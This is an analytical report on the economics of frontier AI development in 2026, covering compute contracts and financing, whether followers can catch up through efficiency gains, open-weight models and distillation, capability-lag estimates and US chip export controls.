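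OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. Anthropic's compute cost about 40% as much as OpenAI's in 2025. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, it will spend about $29 billion in the year, nearly 60% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. Parekh put OpenAI's long-term commitments at $750 billion in September, when Anthropic's were $517 billion.

Compute accounts for most spending at both large and small developers. It made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 62% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year and 57% of MiniMax's in the first nine months. A small developer can't offset the cost of compute by employing fewer people, since wages and other costs are the smaller part of its budget.

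### Why money raised today does not buy a run today

Developers have to reserve compute long before they can use it. Anthropic signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025, and the minimum payments start in November 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big cloud companies:

| Cloud provider | Minimum payment | Period |
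|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The Microsoft contract lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft may deliver late, since it told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule. Anthropic has also arranged for another $125–150 billion of Google's chips, to use between 2028 and 2031.

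Chips can be installed fairly quickly. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Buildings and electricity take longer, because a usable site needs permits, a large power connection and equipment. So few companies already control such sites that Anthropic's data-centre project spread its five sites across several developers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that one of these developers, TeraWulf, recorded a separate lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a July 2026 filing, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. A company that signed a similar lease at the same time would miss at least the next six-month window, and probably two or three.

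Long contracts also create a forecasting problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. The company may lose customers to competitors if it books too little, or be unable to pay if it books too much. Amodei said it plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak.

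A developer that has booked too little compute can rent more at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and that this was one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. If the short-term compute had been about 11% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even.

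The other reason for the loss was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence that compute was cripplingly expensive. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge, is better evidence. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term compute, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

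Anthropic's deal with xAI gives a rough upper limit for the premium. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, more than double the $2.60 in the worked example, and the example run would cost $6.4 billion. The real price must be lower because the payment also covers chips in Colossus 2.

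Hyperscalers expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), but even that would not produce enough compute to meet demand. A newcomer therefore competes for chips with companies that have signed contracts and with the cloud providers' own AI teams. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first. To reduce that dependence, Anthropic has started leasing dedicated infrastructure through partners who find the land and power, and it expects this cheaper capacity to replace some of its short-term compute.

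### Can a newcomer borrow the money?

Epoch AI argues in its study of Anthropic's financing that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading developers. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Lenders then supplied nearly that much, mostly before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

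Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company created to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt at any point roughly matches the value of the hardware they could claim if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom, which profits from each sale, guarantees most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

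Broadcom's guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. That figure overstates the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Google similarly covers part of the data centre lenders' losses if the company that rents the buildings for Anthropic fails to pay.

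This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to hold the full price of its clusters in cash, but much weaker evidence about newcomers. Anthropic already had billions in revenue and a leading model, and two large suppliers were willing to take on part of the risk because they wanted to sell it more chips. Some investors were willing to bear the risk of lending to an AI developer directly, but the $4.5 billion they lent without a guarantee was only about 13% of the total. A company with no customers would have to persuade a supplier to support it, or pay lenders much more than 8.5%.

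Suppliers also invest in developers. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to invest another $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next decade for up to 5 gigawatts of compute (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Few companies can offer a cloud provider an order that large in return for investment.

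### Does revenue from one model pay for the next?

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that economies of scale may push the market for large AI models towards concentration. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, while the cost of serving it rises with use. A developer with more customers can therefore spread the training cost over more sales, and whatever remains after serving them can fund a larger run. If the larger run produces a better model, that model attracts more customers, and the cycle repeats. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the same loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI.

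Anthropic's accounts show how strong this effect can be. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in sales and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers. The remaining $13.9 billion was more than twice its research compute bill of about $6.5 billion. A rival with a tenth of the sales and the same serving costs per dollar of sales would have had $1.4 billion left. To match Anthropic's spending on research compute, it would have needed about $5.1 billion more from investors in those six months, before paying any staff.

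Revenue is very unevenly distributed. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August 2026. Every other company dedicated to developing models, including the Chinese developers and Mistral, was below $1 billion at its latest figure, from late 2025 or 2026. The two leaders' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. But no accounting difference could explain so large a gap between them and the rest.

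Revenue may not protect the leaders for long. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future payments, a small fraction of what Anthropic had committed to pay its suppliers. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If a rival produced a better model, Anthropic could lose customers quickly and still owe its cloud providers the minimum payments.

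Anthropic's history is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. In 2023 its revenue was $41 million, less than a tenth of its compute bill. OpenAI was far larger and had ChatGPT, yet by 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Investors covered the gap between Anthropic's revenue and its spending, and by mid-2026 they had put $141.1 billion into the company. The loop made it hard to catch up on sales alone, but outside money could replace sales for several years.

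The cost of competing has grown too large for most investors. In 2023, Anthropic could lose ten times its revenue because its compute cost only $433 million. Six months of research compute alone now costs about fifteen times as much, so a newcomer following the same path would need backers willing to lose many billions of dollars before its first successful product.

### Two late entrants: xAI and Meta

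xAI shows that a newcomer with enough money can build a frontier-scale cluster quickly. By mid-2025 it had trained Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list at the time. At the end of that year its two main data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the worked example. If access to a large run were the main barrier, xAI had overcome it.

xAI did not stay near the top. Its best model in the first half of 2026 was well outside the frontier cut-off, and the company agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI had annualised revenue of less than $1 billion, so the rental could bring in at least fifteen times what xAI earned from its own products. SpaceX and Anthropic kept extending the arrangement, and by October their deals were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

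The deal supports the argument about revenue more than the argument about fixed costs, because Anthropic had enough paying customers to outbid xAI for the use of xAI's own chips. It doesn't mean xAI has given up. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, several times the capacity of Colossus 1, and the rental income could help pay for its next models.

Meta had developed AI models for years, but it made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers very large pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta already owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI and half to its recommendation systems, so it could move existing chips to frontier AI. It also signed large deals to rent compute from Google,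 Oracle and CoreWeave.

By the first half of 2026 Meta had a model just inside the frontier cut-off, though its position has been borderline since. Its progress shows a determined company can get close to the frontier in less than a year. But Meta could pay for the attempt from its advertising business and had bought its chips before the 2026 shortage, so it avoided the two obstacles that stop most companies.

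Few other companies could pay for a competitive run without outside help. Amazon and Microsoft probably could, but they earn money by renting their chips to frontier developers, and would have to turn some of that business away to train a frontier model of their own.

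## Do cheaper methods and open models let others catch up?

A company that can't pay for a competitive training run today can often afford to repeat it a few years later, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. By then the leaders have built better models, partly because of the same improvements. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly three to four months behind the leading models on general tests and four to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

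### Two effects of better efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. Efficiency rises when hardware provides more operations per dollar, or when better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. More developers can then afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

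Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 operations and a follower with 10^26. Both use the same methods, and improvements to them halve the operations needed for a given result every eight months. After about 27 months, training is ten times as efficient, and the follower can match the leader's first model. But the leader's training has improved by the same amount. Its newest model is as good as one that would have taken 10^28 operations with the original methods, so the follower is still a factor of ten behind.

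The result changes if the companies also add chips. In the table, "quadruples" means that a company uses four times as many operations each year as the year before, which is about how fast OpenAI's compute has grown.

| Growth in compute | Time for the follower to reach the leader's starting level | Leader's advantage by then |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company adds any | 27 months | 10 times |
| Both quadruple every year | 11 months | 10 times |
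| Only the leader quadruples | 27 months | About 215 times |

The follower has the same compute disadvantage in the first two rows, but its lag is less than half as long in the second. When the whole field moves faster, the same compute disadvantage produces a shorter lag. A lag of a few months is therefore weak evidence that a follower has nearly as much compute as the leader.

Some followers have done much better than this example predicts. DeepSeek's V4 Pro outscored xAI's Grok 4 nine months later with an estimated fiftieth of the training compute. At the example's rate of improvement, nine months of better methods would have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute badly. But DeepSeek probably also had better methods than xAI, or help from other companies' models.

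Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every developer has equal access to new methods, spends a constant amount and uses only models it trained itself. They also note that a leader's advantage could matter less or more than its size suggests, depending on the task. On some tasks, extra performance eventually stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so followers only had to reach the same level. In financial trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, a slightly better model may win most of the time, and its owner could keep most of the profit.

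### How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. They also cite a claim by the company Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the original $4.6 million, a fall of about threefold a year.

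*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected a similar rate for frontier models. It forecast that the cost of training a model at any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Most of this would come from better algorithms. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, they reduce the cost by a factor of about 180 in five years, and cheaper hardware has to provide only the remaining factor of 5.5.

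At that rate, repeating the $2.9 billion run from early 2026 would cost about $180 million after two years and $3 million after five. If the leaders' spending kept growing at its recent pace, a competitive run would cost about $26 billion after two years. Hundreds of companies could pay $180 million, but the model they trained would only match one from two years earlier.

CNAS also forecast that developers without access to better chips would reach frontier capabilities two to three years after the leaders. In 2026, Chinese developers have been much closer than that. Their smaller lag doesn't refute the forecast, which assumed export controls that worked as well as possible. Whether the actual controls caused the lag is a separate question.

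A more recent estimate from Epoch AI is much higher, but it measures the cost of using a model, not training one. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI had fallen by 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year, as Stewart (2026) reported in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The cost of using a model can fall faster than the cost of training one, because a developer can train a small model for longer than usual to make it as good as a larger one, which makes it more expensive to train but cheaper to run. The 13-fold figure would therefore greatly overstate how quickly a new developer's training bill falls.

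### Do returns to scale shrink enough for followers to converge?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer with a small, fixed budget will eventually come close to the leaders. They start from a published formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as the training compute C grows:

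loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, so the first increases reduce the loss a lot and later ones hardly reduce it.

In their main example, a leader and a follower both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower never raises its budget, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Their formula gives these differences:

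| Years | Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps spending more. The timing depends on how quickly loss is assumed to fall as compute grows. With an older estimate, in which it falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

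The conclusion about loss follows from the assumptions, but a small difference in loss may not mean a small difference in ability. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the follower's 97%. Users would hardly notice the difference on a single step, but on a task with 100 steps, the leader's model would succeed 37% of the time and the follower's 5%. When Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on a multiple-choice exam, they also found that the leader kept its advantage longer when a task required more correct answers in a row.

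The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed collection of text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain how far it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that no human wrote down. This is a serious limitation because both are now a large part of frontier development.

Their own data were mixed. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models on a harder version of the exam. But when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Later evidence on open-weight models doesn't show quick convergence either. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about seven points on its Capabilities Index in October 2025 and eight points in the first months of 2026. Real followers increase their budgets every year, so they should be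 converging faster than the follower in the model.

### Do new methods mainly help the largest developers?

Three of the same researchers and several colleagues then tested the assumption in *Meek Models* that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), sought to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

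Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested factors, such as better data, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

Much of the missing progress seemed to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the typical compute of a notable model in 2023:

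| Improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. On this evidence, the performance effect is much stronger for developers with a lot of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea in the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Take a leader with T = 100 and a follower with T = 10. If A is 10, their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. If A rises to 100, the leader's capability rises to 10,000 and the follower's stays at 100, because the follower lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithms. The paper also suggests that developers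 may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a company with less compute might look for different methods and find some that suit it better.

The finding weakens the case for convergence but doesn't overturn it. If the follower in *Meek Models* gets a 1.4-fold gain from algorithms each year instead of a 2.8-fold gain, its largest gap in loss doubles to 0.40, but the gap still shrinks eventually. After ten years it is 0.29 instead of 0.09.

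The result also applies more to universities and small start-ups than to the companies closest to the frontier. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10^25 operations, far above the largest scale in the study, so it should have had nearly the full benefit of Transformers. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending their trend across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

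Companies close behind the frontier may find it harder to discover new methods than to use them. A technique that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment. A company with little research compute may therefore reject it and have to wait for a larger competitor to test and publish it. CNAS noted in 2024 that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models.

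### How far behind were followers in 2026?

Researchers usually measure a capability lag by taking a new model's score and finding the earliest date when a leading model had reached it. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for followers in general, though some followers, including xAI, keep the weights of their main models private.

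Epoch AI made a general estimate with its Capabilities Index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of that index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

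| Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI's index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| General, Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| General, Artificial Analysis's index | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 months |
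| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Just under 7 months |

Raschka measured the lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo on 3 December. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Ergo was already 175 days behind when Amazon released it, two days before the measurement. With a cut-off of half a year, Moonshot easily counts as a frontier developer on this index, and Amazon only just does.

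It's unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. But the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI found for models released from January to September 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is a weak basis for a forecast, though, because it conflicts with Epoch AI's result and Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

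### The government tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results for 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

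| Result | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for the previous best open-weight model |
| Vulnerabilities that gave the model full control over what code runs | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading US models |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest closed models |

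Kimi K3 was clearly better than any other open-weight model the two institutes had tested and weaker than the leading closed models. The size of the gap depends on how the tests are scored. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned nearly a third of the available credit but never achieved the most serious kind of attack. In the network test, it got more than half as far as the leaders on average but completed the test only about a sixth as often.

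These results overstate the difference between the models as ordinary people could use them. The institutes turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary users would have had those safeguards on. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

### Why different tests give different lags

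Long tasks are harder for followers than short ones, for the reason the 100-step example shows. AISI found this pattern in one model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI couldn't determine whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cybersecurity skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also considered this result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had far fewer simulations to compare.

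Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model with the same set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. Strong models all get nearly full marks on an old test, so followers appear to have caught up. On a very hard test, the weaker models may all score near zero, so their ranking is mostly chance.

A lag measured in months may not show how far an open model is behind the newest one. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago the leaders were at GLM-5.2's level, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach Fable 5's. Raschka's dates, from a different index, suggest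 it took roughly five months at most. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, became available as an open-weight model 148 days after it.

Eight points on Epoch AI's index would equal nearly seven months of progress at the average pace since late 2024, but Epoch AI measured a lag of only four months. Leading scores have risen faster than that average in 2026, so eight points now represent less time.

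All these estimates use public models. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, and the true lag between developers would then be longer than outside tests can show.

### Distillation

Some followers may stay close to the leaders through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer that has the teacher's weights can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A competitor usually sees only the finished text, so it sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

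Distillation can be very cheap. If a follower buys a million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, it pays $100,000 for 5 billion tokens. The leader may have spent billions of dollars on the experiments and reinforcement learning that taught its model to solve those problems. The follower still needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers, so distillation removes only part of the cost of catching up.

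A follower that relies on distillation can't start until the leader releases a model. It then has to collect that model's answers, train on them and release its own version. If that takes three months, the follower will always be at least three months behind. Its model also tends to copy the mistakes of the leader's model, and learns little about problems that model can't solve. If the leaders stopped improving their public models, or kept the best ones to themselves, the follower would lose its source of better answers.

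A student model can still overtake its teacher. Its developer can combine answers from several teachers, keep only solutions that pass an automatic check, and then use reinforcement learning to find better ones. But at that point the developer is doing original research and needs enough compute for its own experiments. Distillation can get a company to the start of that work much faster than it could get there alone.

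Leading companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning or blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. They can't prevent it entirely while they sell their models' answers to the public. They also use distillation themselves to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, which is one reason the price of using AI falls so quickly.

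Developers rarely disclose how much they have learned from competitors' models, so when a company is close behind the leaders, it's hard to tell how much of that is due to distillation and how much to good engineering. The distinction would matter a lot if the company got more chips. A company with strong methods of its own could use the chips to challenge for the lead, while one that mainly imitates would have to develop such methods first.

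A company can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapt it without paying for pretraining. But it then depends on another developer to train and release the next version, and few developers release open-weight models near the frontier. In the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), most of the early models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Nearly all those since the start of 2025 came from Chinese developers, with OpenAI's gpt-oss as the main exception.

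Those developers have far less money than the leaders. According to Stewart, researchers Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu estimated that six leading Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, together had about $11 billion in annualised AI revenue. That is roughly a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total.

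## What do US export controls now allow and forbid?

As of December 2026, BIS will consider applications to sell Chinese companies AI chips up to about a third faster than an H100, and by default refuses applications to sell them anything faster. Chinese companies could for a long time avoid this limit by renting chips in other countries, but since 19 November a new rule has restricted rentals of more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Companies in the Gulf need a licence to buy advanced chips, while those in most of Europe don't.

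### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS introduced the current controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to a JD Supra summary from the time. A chip needed an export licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

BIS now calls the arithmetic score total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but the multiplier is half as large, so the score is the same.

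Nvidia could comply with the 2022 rule just by slowing the links between chips, as it did with the H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed that option by dropping the link-speed test. Since 17 November 2023, any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence. Some slower chips also need one if their performance is high for their size, because a company could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several small ones.

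The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. BIS applies its strictest chip rules to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence to buy the chips.

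BIS had to repeat this last point in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It had stopped enforcing a different chip rule a year earlier, but the requirement for Chinese-owned companies remained in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

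Two further rules made it harder for China to produce its own AI chips. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment, including some items that foreign companies make with US technology. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, requires companies that make chips for others, such as TSMC, to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

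### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

The Biden administration published its last major chip rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for buyers that the administration trusted. One of these exceptions covered 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

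The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while countries such as China and Russia remained blocked. All other countries, from Singapore to Saudi Arabia, faced a cap on the computing power they could import. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) reported that a December 2024 draft capped each middle-tier country at 507 million TPP in 2025, or about 32,000 H100s, though this figure could have changed before the rule was published.

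Companies that met strict security standards could build more in these countries. The draft let them build clusters of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in early 2027. BIS chose these sizes to stay about a year behind the largest clusters it expected anyone to build. Even the 2027 limit would have been well below the 468,000 H100-equivalents used in the earlier example of a large training run in early 2026. Companies could place no more than a quarter of their AI compute outside the top tier, and US companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

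Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after the industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, so it stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. The withdrawal also removed the rule's control on exporting the weights of powerful closed models.

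The government also changed its position on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. The H20's TPP is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which effectively stopped sales. In August the government offered licences in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). In December President Trump announced a similar arrangement for the much faster H200, with a 25% share.

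### Selling H200-class chips to China

BIS put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides applications for certain chips case by case if the exporter meets the conditions in the table. Previously it reviewed these applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason to approve.

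| Condition | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Availability | The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared |
| Volume | Total sales to China and Macau are no more than half of total shipments to US users |
| US supply | The sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US customers |
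| Testing | An independent US laboratory has checked each shipment |
| Users | No military users or companies under certain US restrictions, and a list of remote users from China and seven other places |
| Security | The buyer has physical security and screens its own customers |

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but faster memory, and it falls well below both performance ceilings. AMD's MI325X is only just below them. Nvidia's B200 is too fast to qualify.

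The volume limit depends on how many of the same chip the exporter has shipped to US users since launch. If US users had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. Combined, those chips would match the peak speed of the 468,000 H100s in the worked example, although many Chinese companies would compete for them. The limit applies to each product separately, so AMD's chips would add to the total.

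Taken literally, the conditions allow no H20 exports. Nvidia made the chip for China and didn't sell it to US customers, so a cap of half its US sales is zero. BIS lists "less advanced chips" among those the rule covers, but that seems to mean chips such as the H100 that US companies also bought.

The supply condition could be the hardest to meet during a shortage. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, taking normal waiting times into account. It must also show that production for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users. Nvidia's largest US customers would buy more chips if they could, so a strict official could refuse almost any application under this condition, while a lenient one could accept long waiting times as normal.

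Every shipment must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States that has its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory confirms the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds, and can do this by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. This should stop a company from selling a faster chip under an approved name, but the tests can't show who will use the chips after they arrive.

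Some Chinese developers can't use this route. The exporter must certify that the sale doesn't involve a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. BIS added Z.ai to that list in January 2025. Listed companies can't rent the approved H200s from another Chinese company either. BIS also extended the list's restrictions to companies owned by listed organisations, but in November 2025 it suspended this change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

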